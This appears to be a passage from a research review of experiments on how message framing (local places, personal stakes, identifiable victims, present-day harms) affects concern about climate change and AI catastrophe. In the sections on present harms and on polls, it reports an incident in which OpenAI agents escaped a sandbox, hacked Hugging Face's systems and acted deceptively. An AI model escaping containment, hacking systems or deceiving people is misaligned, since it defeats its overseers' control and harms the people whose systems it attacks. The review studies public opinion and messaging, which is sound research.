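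Later experiments have also had mixed results. University of Florida's *For Action on the Climate, Keep Your Messages Local* (2015) recommends local messages based on an experiment by Wiest, Raymond and Clawson, in which readers saw regional impacts as riskier than global ones. Keller and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Chu and Yang in which Americans' support for climate policy rose when they saw impacts in their own country instead of abroad, but Chu and Yang found no such effect in two papers from 2020.

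Climate Outreach's *Is local always better* describes an experiment in which one group read about the effects of climate change in Vermont and another read about its effects elsewhere. In both groups, people with strong "self-transcendent" values, which put the welfare of others and of nature above self-interest, were more concerned about climate change than other people were.

### Floods in Germany and Madagascar

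Keller and colleagues tested the effect of affinity in an experiment with 972 UK residents. One group read a news article about a flood in Germany, and another read the same article set in Madagascar. Both versions described the same damage, told the same personal stories and included the same paragraph on climate change. Only the references to place differed. A third group read a general article about climate change and flooding that named no places or people.

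The researchers avoided using a British flood because readers might have lived through one or might live far from it. In a pilot study, people who read about a flood in Germany felt about as much affinity with the place as people who read about one in the UK. But the pilot had only 99 participants, spread over four countries, so Germany may be a poor substitute for the UK. The main experiment tested reactions to floods in more and less familiar foreign countries, so it can't show how people would react to a flood near their home.

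| Average answer | Flood in Germany | Flood in Madagascar | General article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness, worry, helplessness and grief (1 to 5) | 3.47 | 3.49 | 3.23 |
| Shame and embarrassment (1 to 5) | 1.65 | 1.94 | 2.38 |
| Perceived risk to oneself | 3.36 | 3.31 | 3.34 |
| Perceived risk to society | 4.04 | 4.05 | 4.11 |
| Support for climate policies (1 to 5) | 4.01 | 4.05 | 4.03 |
| Donation from a possible £50 prize | £17.30 | £17.50 | £17.50 |

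Risk perception, policy support and donations were almost identical across the countries. Keller and colleagues also ran equivalence tests that they hadn't planned in advance, with a small effect as the limit, and all the averages counted as equivalent. The results suggest that affinity gives little or no advantage. For policy support, the 95% interval for the difference between the countries extends only to about 0.05 points in Germany's favour, which is less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

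Emotions did differ somewhat. When participants summarised the article as if writing to a friend, those who had read about Germany used more emotional language than those who had read about Madagascar, but the two groups reported about the same sadness and worry. Participants reported the least shame and embarrassment after reading about the German flood and the most after reading the general article, perhaps because an article without victims left them thinking about their own share of the blame.

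The stronger language may not have led to anything else because people can deal with distress without acting on the problem. About a fifth of participants described ways of calming themselves or a friend, some by pointing out that the flood was far away or that the article was fictional. Only 14% mentioned doing something about climate change or flooding, and many others felt they could do little.

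The null result could also be due to two effects cancelling out. Readers found Germany more familiar and its people more like themselves, but they cared slightly more about Madagascar and thought it much more vulnerable. Familiarity could have raised concern about the German flood as much as sympathy raised concern about the one in Madagascar. Caring about a place is part of being attached to it, so the experiment tests closeness and similarity better than it tests attachment.

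### What the letters to Congress measured

Aaron Sparks's experiment in California, reported in *Climate Change in Your Backyard* (2021), found that messages emphasising nearness in time and place had no effect on activism. The paper is nevertheless a popular source for the claim that nearness leads to political action. Climate Advocacy Lab's summary for campaigners, which has the same title, wrongly reports that these messages raised activism among Californians by 11%. That figure comes from a different experiment, which didn't test nearness in time or place.

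In the California experiment, 604 people answered questions about climate change. Some then saw a map of projected temperatures for California or for the whole world, and everyone rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to join a group, attend a protest, give money or post about climate change. The average was 2.9 points higher among people who saw the California map than in the control group, but the 95% interval ran from about −2 to 8, which includes zero. The California map didn't increase letters or other contact with members of Congress either.

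Sparks suggests that the earlier questions had already made everyone think about climate change. The map also showed future temperatures, so it may have made the problem seem nearer in place but farther off in time. For the measure of contact, the paper reports that 55% of participants took action, but the 36 who wrote a message and the 114 who clicked through to contact details make up only 25% of the sample.

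The positive result comes from a separate sample of 609 people across the United States. Each person chose the country's most important problem from a list that included crime, healthcare and the environment. Later in the survey, everyone was told they could write a short message to their member of Congress. Half also read "Please tell them how [selected issue] affects you personally." In that group 37% wrote a message, compared with 26% of the others, a relative increase of about 42%.

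That is a large effect for one sentence, but nearness may not be the cause. The sentence makes a direct request and gives people something to write about, which helps when they face an empty text box. A fairer comparison would have asked the other group to explain how the issue affects the country. The participants had also just picked the issue as the most important one, so the result offers little evidence about persuading people who don't yet care.

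### Protecting a house and supporting a policy

The strongest field evidence for local wording comes from bushfire emails that Nobel and Hiscox tested with an Australian bank. The bank emailed 12,985 customers who owned homes in fire-prone parts of New South Wales, advising them to clear their gutters, keep the lawn short and move anything flammable. One version named the customer's suburb in the subject line and header. That version doubled the click rate, but only from 31 clicks to 62, or about one extra click for every 200 emails.

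Both versions named the suburb in the body of the email and warned that the customer's property might be in a bushfire-prone area, so customers who read either version learned that the danger was local. The experiment tested whether giving the place name more prominence helped, and the name may simply have made the email look less like a mass mailing. Nobel and Hiscox didn't measure felt distance or attachment, and a landlord who had never lived in the suburb would have had the same financial reason to click as a family who had lived there for decades. Clicks also don't show whether customers prepared their properties for a fire.

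Still, one would expect local messages to work best at encouraging private protection because, as with the Californian farmers' irrigation, the person who acts gets most of the benefit. Nobel and Hiscox also cite other researchers' view that local messages work only if readers care about the place and feel able to respond. Their email met the second condition by listing three jobs that most people could do in an afternoon.

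But the contrast between private and collective action is probably too simple. Nobel and Hiscox describe an experiment in which vivid images of a local school after a major earthquake made people more willing to sign a petition for strengthening buildings. Signing a petition is a collective act, but the strengthening would protect the kind of building in the images. Local messages may therefore help most when the proposed remedy protects the place in the message, whether a homeowner or a government carries it out.

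The available studies can't settle this because they used different audiences and messages and measured different outcomes: clicks for the emails, willingness to sign a petition in the school experiment, and support for national climate policies in Keller and colleagues' study. A better test would give people the same message about a local danger and then offer them a private precaution, a local public project and a national policy. It should also test whether people will put money or effort into each. Approving of a policy in a survey takes neither, so the fact that others share the benefit better explains why people don't act than why they don't approve.

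### Local data centres and a global catastrophe

Messages about AI can also mention places that are far from the reader. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) tested messages about AI's environmental effects with 2,142 Americans. The negative messages compared AI's possible electricity use with that of Ireland, the Netherlands, Argentina and Sweden. Support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies rose by 5.4 points on a scale from −100 to 100, although nothing in the messages concerned the reader's own area. The experiment didn't include a local version, so it can't show whether one would have raised support more.

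Ashkinaze and colleagues set their stories in participants' own lives, but this changed many personal details besides the place. Neither their experiments nor Menon and Zhang's compare an AI catastrophe in the reader's area with the same catastrophe elsewhere, so they provide no direct evidence on whether a local setting would raise concern.

Data centres are an obvious subject for a local message because they are one of the few parts of the AI industry that people might live next to. But a resident may oppose one because it uses scarce water, hums all night or pushes up electricity bills. The company could deal with each complaint without making AI any safer, for example by recycling water, fitting quieter fans and paying for a new power line. Building the data centre 50 miles away might also satisfy the neighbours, but it would not reduce the risk of extinction.

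Local opposition could still slow AI development if enough towns refused permission. Campaigners would gain time without making anyone more worried about catastrophe, and they might lose their allies as soon as the companies offered cheaper electricity.

An experiment could separate these motives by telling some respondents that a proposed data centre would be built in their county and others that it would be built in another state. Half of each group would read about water, noise and electricity bills, and the other half would read that the company planned to train AI there that it might not be able to control. Researchers would then ask whether respondents opposed the data centre and whether they supported a national limit on AI development. If placing the data centre nearby raised opposition to it but not support for the limit, people would be defending their area without becoming keener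 to restrain AI.

Messages about jobs and infrastructure have similar problems. A message about layoffs at a local employer could lead people to want retraining or a new factory. A message about an AI system cutting off a city's power for a month would describe something more like a catastrophe, but readers could respond by storing water and buying a generator.

Human extinction would affect every place, but a writer can still name one of them. A reader in Leeds who loves the city may find "everyone in Leeds would die" more upsetting than a sentence about humanity. But Spence and Pidgeon's result suggests that the reader may then picture the loss of one city, which is far smaller than the loss of everyone, and so think of the danger as less severe.

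The success of the bushfire emails is also hard to repeat with warnings about extinction, because nobody can protect just one house or city from extinction. A local warning would have to persuade people to support a policy that protects everywhere else just as much.

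## Messages about personal stakes and individual victims

Extinction would kill every reader, so a campaigner who can't present it as a local threat can still try to make it personal. A message can be personal because it is about the reader, people like the reader, or one named stranger. Suppose criminals use AI to imitate voices on the phone. A bank could warn a customer that a gang has her number and a recording of her son. A charity could warn retired teachers that people like them are losing their savings. A newspaper could tell the story of Marta, a woman in Lisbon who sent €9,000 after hearing what sounded like her daughter crying.

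Marta's story is easy to picture, but a reader without children learns little from it about their own danger. The bank's warning may be dull, but it presents the customer as a target. How personal the charity's warning feels depends on whether readers think they belong to the group. A story about one victim can therefore raise concern by being vivid, without making the danger feel nearer to the reader.

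### One victim or a statistic

People often give more to one identified person in need than to a large group. Psychologists call this the identifiable victim effect, though experiments haven't found it consistently. For her honours thesis, Tabi Ward tested whether the effect applies to AI harms. Her team wrote short stories about harms such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. Each story had one version about an individual victim and another that used statistics to describe the scale of the problem. The team drafted them with ChatGPT in 2023 and edited them to match in length and tone.

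The 1,794 participants in the US, the UK and Australia each read one story and rated their concern about AI risks before and after. They came from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research, and may not represent the public. Concern rose whichever story people read. But everyone read a story, so part of the rise could have come from answering the same questions twice or from guessing what the researchers hoped to find.

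Both versions share those problems, so the comparison between them is more reliable. Readers of the victim stories were 0.06 more concerned than readers of the statistical version (p = 0.016). If the figure is in points on the concern scale, as the researchers' notation suggests, six in every hundred readers moving up by one point would be enough to produce it. If it is in standard deviations, it is slightly smaller than the average effect of 0.08 that Rode and colleagues found for climate messages.

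With about 900 people per version, an experiment can usually detect only differences of 0.13 standard deviations or more. Asking about concern beforehand can lower that limit, because researchers can then adjust for most of the initial differences between people. If the answers before and after correlate at r, the limit is multiplied by √(1 − r²). A correlation of 0.8 would lower it to 0.08.

Ward's team attribute the victim stories' advantage to vividness. Participants rated these stories as more vivid, and in a mediation analysis vividness accounted for 0.04 of the 0.06 advantage, while a sense of control over the risk accounted for almost none of it. But the researchers didn't randomly assign vividness, so this analysis has the same weakness as the one for the As-If Machine.

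The most compelling story was about the victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. It described a hypothetical future, while the others came from news reports, so a story apparently doesn't need a real victim to be effective. But a nerve agent is also deadlier than a deepfake, which could explain why this story was more compelling. None of the stories was about extinction, and the researchers measured concern about AI but not support for limits on it.

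### Telling workers their own risk

Studies of messages about harm to the reader mostly concern job loss, because researchers can give workers a risk figure for their own occupation. Golin and Rauh (2022), in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, surveyed 4,284 American workers and jobseekers aged 24 to 54. Participants first estimated their chance of losing their job, or failing to find one, within ten years because of automation, robots or AI. The average estimate was 35%. Half then saw a risk figure for their occupation and learned whether it was higher or lower than their own estimate.

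The figure was only the average answer people in similar jobs had given in a 2020 survey. Some participants heard it came from people like them, and others that it came from expert economists at Oxford, where economists had analysed the survey. The label made no significant difference.

About 55% of those who saw a figure learned that the risk was higher than they had thought. Among those who had underestimated it by less than 50 percentage points, support for redistribution, such as higher taxes and more generous benefits, was 0.12 standard deviations higher than in the control group, and the stated likelihood of joining or staying in a union rose by 2.8 percentage points. Among those who had underestimated it by more, the increases were 0.34 standard deviations and 9.3 percentage points. Learning that the risk was lower than expected had no clear effect on either outcome.

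A more ordinary surprise has a small effect. By Golin and Rauh's main estimate, a worker who learned that the risk was 20 points higher than expected would move about 0.10 standard deviations towards redistribution. Of that, 0.06 would come from receiving any figure and 0.04 from the size of the gap.

The experiment also shows how far a correlation can overstate the effect of a message. In the control group, workers with no fear of automation wanted an average income tax rate below 15%, while those certain of losing their jobs wanted about 33%. But seeing a figure 100 points above their own estimate raised workers' preferred rate by only 1.9 points. They may not have fully believed the figure. If they moved their estimates one-fifth of the way towards it, as in the earlier example about forecasts, a rise in fear from 0% to 100% would add 9.5 points to the preferred rate, which is still only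 about half of the gap in the control group.

Lergetporer, Wedel and Werner (2023) surveyed 3,012 workers in Germany for *Automatability of Occupations, Workers’ Labor-Market Expectations, and Willingness to Train*. They told a randomly chosen group what share of the core tasks in their occupation a machine could already do. On average, workers had underestimated this share, especially in occupations that were easiest to automate. The information raised workers' concern about their professional future by 0.10 standard deviations.

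The information also made workers in highly automatable occupations more willing to train. Their stated likelihood of taking further training rose by 4.6 percentage points, from 37.6%, and their likelihood of retraining for a different career rose by 5.2 points. Workers in less automatable occupations hardly changed their plans. But workers who received the information were no more likely to request details of training programmes and funding, though doing so is much easier than taking a course.

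### Retraining or political demands

The German workers became more willing to retrain, while the Americans wanted more redistribution but had no greater intention of retraining. The German result fits the earlier pattern of farmers' irrigation and bushfire precautions, since a worker who learns a new trade keeps the whole benefit. But the American result shows that a personal threat can also lead to political demands. Lergetporer and colleagues don't list any political outcomes, so the German workers may also have wanted more from their government.

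The information itself may explain part of the difference. People told that a machine can do 60% of their tasks have a reason to learn other tasks, while people told they have a 60% chance of losing their job have a reason to get insurance. The countries also differ. A 2020 German law lets the Federal Employment Agency pay up to the full cost of long training courses, depending on the employer's size.

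Redistribution is also a form of insurance, so workers who demand it may be protecting themselves. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of how parliaments debate AI and work, summarises earlier research in which workers at risk from automation tended to support compensation but not necessarily social investment, which includes spending on skills. In Golin and Rauh's study, very bad news seemed to raise support for publicly funded adult training by close to 10 percentage points, though the estimate was imprecise, while leaving people's own plans to retrain unchanged.

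Neither benefits nor training would slow AI down, so these experiments are a poor guide to support for limits on its development. An unpublished 2025 experiment by Anelli and colleagues is a better guide. They showed workers videos of a language model doing the most frequent core task in their occupation. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports that the videos affected support for AI regulation and a tax on automation, but not for traditional redistribution. Perhaps people think about restraining AI when they watch it do their work, but about their income when they are given a probability of job loss.

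*The Microfoundations of Economic Attitudes in the Age of AI*, a 2026 conference paper, describes an experiment that corrects people's beliefs about their own automation risk and measures their economic anxiety and policy support. Measuring both in the same people would help show whether those who become most anxious also change their minds about policy. The published overview doesn't include results.

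Support for a policy doesn't guarantee political action either. In Golin and Rauh's main analysis, a figure 100 points above a worker's own estimate raised by about 5 percentage points the share who didn't intend to vote in the next presidential election. The effect wasn't statistically significant when they analyzed good and bad news separately. Still, frightening people about their own future could increase their support for a policy while making them less likely to vote for it.

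### Worry about oneself and worry about society

The survey by Arntz and colleagues showed that people worry more about the effect of automation and AI on employment in general than on their own jobs. *How can LLMs Support Policy Researchers?* (2026), which compares ways of finding themes in large collections of text, identified a similar belief that AI will affect society broadly but people's own jobs only slightly.

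These views can be consistent. If AI eliminated a quarter of all jobs, everyone could reasonably see it as a major threat to employment, and three-quarters of workers would be right not to fear for their own jobs. But the German workers' underestimates suggest some people feel safer than they should.

Battiston and colleagues tested whether worry about society can change political views without a personal threat. In October and November 2024, they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read a statement by an invented politician, and a control group read none. In the optimistic version, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote AI and automation. In the pessimistic version, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. A balanced version combined the two. No version included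 information about how exposed readers' own jobs were.

| Change from the control group, in percentage points | Optimistic | Balanced | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted politicians to intervene | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Gave job losses as an argument | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
| Were willing to sign a petition | −3.0 | −3.5 | +0.8 (not significant) |

Participants also estimated their chance of losing their job to automation or AI within five years. The statements didn't significantly change these estimates, so fear for one's own job is unlikely to explain why more people wanted politicians to intervene. Battiston and colleagues conclude that the concern was "sociotropic" (about society) rather than "egotropic" (about oneself), and note that Anelli and colleagues, among others, found otherwise. The results may differ because Anelli and colleagues' videos were about each worker's own occupation.

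The pessimistic statement also included a promise to protect workers, so it may have persuaded people by offering a solution as well as by describing a threat. When participants chose specific policies, support for redistribution rose by a similar amount after all three statements, including the optimistic one. Reading about the subject may have been enough to make these policies seem worthwhile.

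The petitions are a rough measure of whether people would act. Participants could choose an optimistic, balanced or pessimistic petition on Change.org, and 45% of the control group were willing to sign one. The pessimistic statement didn't clearly raise that share, though the 95% interval allows for a gain of about 3 percentage points. Only around 3% of all participants actually signed, and the researchers couldn't match signatures to statements. When they questioned 2,991 participants again about two months later, the statements no longer had a detectable effect on demand for intervention.

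Contact with AI at work is different from feeling threatened by it. In a four-country study, *What is Work For?* (2026), workers who reported more exposure to AI in their own jobs were less pessimistic about its wider effects. This is a correlation, and people who like AI may also use it more. But *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) found something similar in an experiment with 1,041 working-age British adults. Using generative AI didn't make them feel more at risk, and it improved their attitudes to the technology, but it also increased their support for progressive social policy.

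### A harm that would strike everyone

An experiment could separate the meanings of "personal" by keeping the harm the same and changing only how the victims are described. Every version could describe criminals using AI to design a nerve agent and releasing it in a railway station, killing 400 people. One version would ask readers to imagine being there, another would say that the dead included people in the reader's line of work, a third would follow a named stranger, and a fourth would give only the number of deaths.

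Researchers don't seem to have run an experiment like this on AI. The experiments with 10,800 participants, which the University of Zurich described, compared headlines about catastrophe with headlines about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation. The two sets of headlines differed in the type of harm as well as the likely victims, so the results can't show whether the victim's identity matters.

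People can worry that AI will take jobs without worrying about their own, because some people will keep theirs. Extinction would kill everyone, so a reader who believes it will happen soon can't also expect to survive it. Telling readers that they would die therefore adds no information about who is at risk, though they may doubt that extinction will happen or picture a smaller catastrophe with survivors.

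Presenting AI catastrophe in personal terms might affect how people feel. Trippenbach and colleagues prefer messages about jobs and children, but a writer can also describe extinction in terms of the reader's life, for instance by mentioning a daughter who would never finish school. The As-If Machine's personalised stories made their issues feel closer to people, but didn't always change their attitudes.

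The experiments on job loss are least useful for predicting what people would do after reading the message, because individuals cannot escape extinction on their own. A frightened reader might put more effort into collective action or decide that nothing they do will help. A message that included a specific limit on AI development and explained how to support it would at least give the reader something to do.

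Whether a story about one victim would help depends on why such stories work. If they work because they are vivid, as Ward's team believe, a writer would do better to follow one person through the catastrophe than to cite a statistic such as "eight billion deaths". But a single victim may also move people because saving her would solve the whole problem in the story, whereas saving one of ten thousand would seem to achieve little. A warning about extinction could have the same appeal without naming anyone, because preventing extinction would save everyone it threatens.

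## Linking present-day AI harms to catastrophe

Campaigners can start with harms that people already see instead of trying to make extinction feel near. Parents worry about children who confide in chatbots, and workers worry about layoffs. In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Campaigners can talk about such harms instead of extinction, mention both without connecting them, or argue that the present harms make extinction more likely than people think.

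Someone who reads about layoffs and extinction on the same page can believe one warning and ignore the other. The argument from present harms works only if readers conclude from something that has happened that something far worse could follow.

### How much an incident should change a forecast

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 5% chance that AI development is heading for catastrophe, then hears about an incident that is twice as likely if it is than if it isn't. Of 100 possible worlds, she would expect 5 to be heading for catastrophe. If the incident happens in 40% of those 5 and 20% of the other 95, it happens in 2 worlds that are heading for catastrophe and 19 that aren't. She must be in one of these 21 worlds, so her estimate should rise to 2 ÷ 21, or about 9.5%.

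The calculation is quicker with odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the incident if catastrophe is coming ÷ chance of the incident if it isn't)

A reader who thinks catastrophe has a 5% chance is giving it odds of 1 to 19. An incident with a likelihood ratio of 2 changes those odds to 2 to 19, or about 9.5%, so she still thinks catastrophe is unlikely. Someone who started at 0.5% would only reach about 1%.

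For many present harms, the likelihood ratio is probably close to 1. Companies would use biased hiring software whether or not AI was going to escape human control, so a story about such software gives readers almost no reason to change their forecast. Layoffs may be slightly better evidence, because AI that can do people's jobs is more capable, and a catastrophe would require capable AI. With a ratio of 1.2, an estimate of 5% would rise to 5.9%.

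An AI system that breaks out of a test and deceives people is better evidence, since a loss of control would involve the same behaviour. But a reader could reasonably think that engineers find and fix faults in every new technology. For that reader the ratio might be 1, and the news would be no reason to worry more about extinction. A second incident would raise the first reader's estimate again, from 9.5% to 17%, if it was independent evidence. If both incidents came from the same flaw in the same company's software, the second would add little.

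Present harms could also help cause a catastrophe. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political effects of existing AI could make other existential risks worse. For example, a convincing fake video might make a nuclear crisis harder to calm. The argument depends on a chain of causes, but the paper, which describes itself as a first step, doesn't estimate how likely any such chain is.

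### Which messages people choose

The best-known evidence for emphasizing present harms instead of extinction comes from Trippenbach and colleagues. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they surveyed 1,063 Americans to find out which of 18 short messages would make people most likely to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

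The survey used maximum difference scaling (MaxDiff), a forced-choice method. Each participant answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time. Messages about jobs had the highest average score, those about children also scored well, and those about existential risk scored lowest.

Forced choice prevents people from calling everything important. It also produces a lot of data, because each participant saw each message an average of 3.3 times, or about 3,500 showings per message. But the scores are relative, so they don't show how much any message alarmed people. Participants had to pick a best message in every question, even if none of the 18 alarmed them.

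The researchers had no control group and didn't measure whether anyone's attitudes changed. Their ranking can't show that a message about jobs makes people more likely to sign a petition than no message, or that it affects their views on extinction. Participants were also predicting what would move them, and they may have been wrong.

The ranking of themes is less firm than that of individual messages because each theme had only three messages. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that made the speaker doubt what was real, did so badly that it greatly lowered its theme's average. People picked the other two mental health messages as best about as often as worst. The paper's abstract also overstates the result by calling existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", since it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

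Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored higher than messages about existential risk, although these weapons also threaten mass death. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the low score for existential risk partly to people avoiding reminders of death, but that should have lowered the score for weapons too. Familiarity may explain more of the gap, because people already know what a nuclear weapon does.

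The researchers' focus groups also suggest a problem with the advice to talk about jobs. Participants cared a great deal about work, but they rarely connected their own risk with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A theme can therefore do best when messages are tested against each other and still lead people to act privately rather than politically.

Trippenbach and Scala, of the Seismic Foundation, wrote the paper with a colleague at the campaign agency Blue State and another at a think tank, the Centre for Future Generations. All four want to prevent an AI catastrophe, so they had no obvious reason to want extinction to rank last. But the ranking supports a strategy Seismic had already developed from its own polling.

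### Whether worry spreads from one harm to another

Critics of extinction warnings have often argued that such warnings distract people from present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in the three experiments mentioned earlier, which had 10,800 participants in total. The first ran in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with another 4,800 Americans.

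Participants read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI catastrophe, about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ only in topic.

The table shows how the catastrophe headlines changed average answers compared with seeing no headlines. "Not significant" means not significant after the researchers corrected for the large number of tests they ran.

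| Judgement | Scale | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause catastrophe | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | not asked | +0.25 |
| AI can cause present harms | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 (not significant) |
| Present harms are likely within ten years | 1 to 10 | not asked | +0.36 (not significant) | +0.07 (not significant) |
| Present harms would have a large impact | 1 to 10 | not asked | −0.42 (just short of significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |

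The headlines made people more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe. If the answers had a standard deviation of about one point, the effect was roughly a quarter of a standard deviation, or three times the average effect Rode and colleagues found for climate messages. But participants answered right after reading, and the result was weaker in the third experiment, which used a 10-point scale for the same question.

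Only one of the six estimates for present harms fits the distraction argument. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the expected impact of present harms 0.42 points lower. This result did not appear again in the third experiment, which was larger. According to *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post on the study, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan once made the distraction argument but has since said he was wrong about it. However, the experiments tested only individual opinion. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, points out that talk of catastrophe could still affect funding or regulators' attention.

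Participants thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophe, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is strange if they took catastrophe to mean extinction. Some may have imagined a milder disaster, and others may have given everything a high score. Either way, the difference in concern seems to come mostly from how likely participants thought each was.

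The effect of the present-harm headlines matters more to a campaigner who wants to start with jobs or children. The article gives regression estimates only for the catastrophe headlines and shows the averages for the other groups in a chart. According to the blog post, this chart shows that the catastrophe headlines raised concern about present harms at least as much as the present-harm headlines did. Many participants may already have known about bias and job losses, so reading about them again made little difference.

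The article doesn't report whether the present-harm headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, which is what campaigners most need to know. Hoes and Gilardi's data are public, so another researcher could estimate this effect without running a new experiment. One reader of the blog post commented that worry could spread from catastrophe to present harms without spreading back. There is good reason to expect this, because people who believe AI could kill everyone must also think it is powerful enough to take jobs, while people can lose a job to AI without thinking it could kill anyone.

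Google search data offer weak evidence that interest can spread the other way. Trippenbach and colleagues show that searches for "AI suicide" jumped in August 2025 after news coverage of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian. Searches for "AI regulation" rose at about the same time, and searches for "AI extinction" had a smaller peak. People may have moved from one subject to the other, or articles about the case may have mentioned both. Searches also reflect curiosity, which is different from concern.

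### From current problems to future ones

Engagious, a research firm, tested an argument that moves from AI's present harms to catastrophe. In July and August 2026, it held two rounds of focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In these dial tests, participants turned a dial to show how they felt about a message as they heard it.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends a script that begins with current problems, such as jobs, data centres and harm to children. The script then moves to emerging problems, above all the Hugging Face attack, and on to future ones, including catastrophic misuse and AI that threatens people on its own. It ends with specific regulations. ControlAI's guide recommends a similar order.

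In the first round, the script failed when it moved from present-day harms to catastrophe. It relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of the Hugging Face attack, in which an OpenAI system escaped its "sandbox" (the closed environment meant to contain it), hacked other systems and acted deceptively. Most participants had not heard of the attack, and many were horrified. Engagious says the change had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that future dangers no longer seemed like implausible scaremongering.

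Participants seem to have reasoned from an incident to a catastrophe. They had heard warnings about catastrophe in both rounds, but a real attack made the warnings easier to believe. The attack may have made catastrophe seem more likely, in which case it mattered more as evidence than because it was recent.

Between the two rounds, however, Engagious also replaced an argument about AI making people "dumber" with one about AI being dehumanising, and in the new script it openly acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction. The news about AI had changed too. The firm didn't randomly assign people to the two scripts, so it couldn't separate the effects of these changes. It had also expected the sequence to work before it began, and its summary mentions no group that heard the same points in another order.

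People in a focus group also hear one another's reactions, so one horrified participant can influence the rest. The groups are too small to estimate what share of the public would respond the same way, and a dial records a reaction in the moment, not a lasting change of mind. Focus groups are better for finding out which parts of a message confuse or annoy people. The summary doesn't name a sponsor or give the number of participants. Engagious describes the script as "pro-safety" and advises on how to win support for regulation, so it makes sense to read its conclusions as campaign advice.

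A survey experiment could test the same ideas on people who have not heard of the attack. One group would read only a warning about extinction, and another only a description of the attack. A third would read both, and a fourth would read both plus an explanation of why the attack makes extinction more likely. If the fourth group became more concerned about extinction than the third, the explanation would have had an effect.

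### Why people reject the extinction warning

Distance is only one reason why people dismiss extinction through AI. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a one-sentence statement that reducing this risk should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. For *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 Americans for their view of the statement and their reasons, then sorted the comments of the 342 who disagreed. A comment could contain several reasons.

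The last column of the table is an inference about how a message about present harms might affect each objection. Rethink Priorities did not test such messages.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed | What a message about present harms might do |
|---|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% | Make AI a higher priority, though not because of extinction |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% | Little, unless the harm makes extinction more believable |
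| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | Show what AI can already do |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% | Contradict this directly, if an AI system has escaped control |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% | Little |

Of the reasons people gave for disagreeing, only "not yet" is clearly about distance in time, and nearly four in five of those who disagreed didn't mention it. Some people who named other priorities were also thinking about time, such as one who called climate change "a closer problem". But others said that nuclear war was worse or that the government had more important things to do, and giving an earlier date for AI catastrophe would not answer those objections.

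The statement's wording may have prompted some of these answers. It compares AI with pandemics and nuclear war, so respondents discussed whether the comparison was fair. Among those who disagreed, 43.3% of younger people mentioned other priorities, compared with 27.8% of older people, and many of these comments were about climate change. Rethink Priorities suggests that comparing AI with other threats could provoke a backlash, even from people who would support action on AI.

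People who denied that AI could cause extinction sometimes had other fears about it. One thought governments would use AI against their own citizens. A campaigner could probably persuade such a person to support some regulation without convincing them that AI could cause extinction.

These explanations have limits. Respondents came from Prolific, the survey site also used by Ward and by Hoes and Gilardi, and Rethink Priorities didn't weight them to match the population. People may also invent reasons for opinions they hold on other grounds. And "not yet" may be a less common objection today, because AI has improved a great deal since 2023, when one respondent argued that a system like Siri that couldn't reliably take dictation was no sign of a looming threat.

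Rethink Priorities also suggests a way to convey urgency that doesn't depend on an early date. Many respondents assumed that if AI couldn't cause extinction now, nobody had to worry about it now. A campaigner could reply that preparation takes many years, an argument that would still hold if the danger were decades away.

### Polls after the Hugging Face attack

If real incidents make catastrophe feel closer, concern should have risen after July 2026. Several polls in September found high levels of it:

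- Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults for Politico from 13 to 15 September. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one.
- Reuters and Ipsos surveyed 1,277 American adults in a four-day poll that ended on 20 September. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 55% thought slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing.
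- Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival.

The 73% is hard to compare with older polls. Trippenbach and colleagues (2025) put concern about losing control of AI at a steady 60% or so, but the older polls included other countries and covered loss of control, which is not the same as a "threat to human survival". The different questions alone could explain the 13-point gap.

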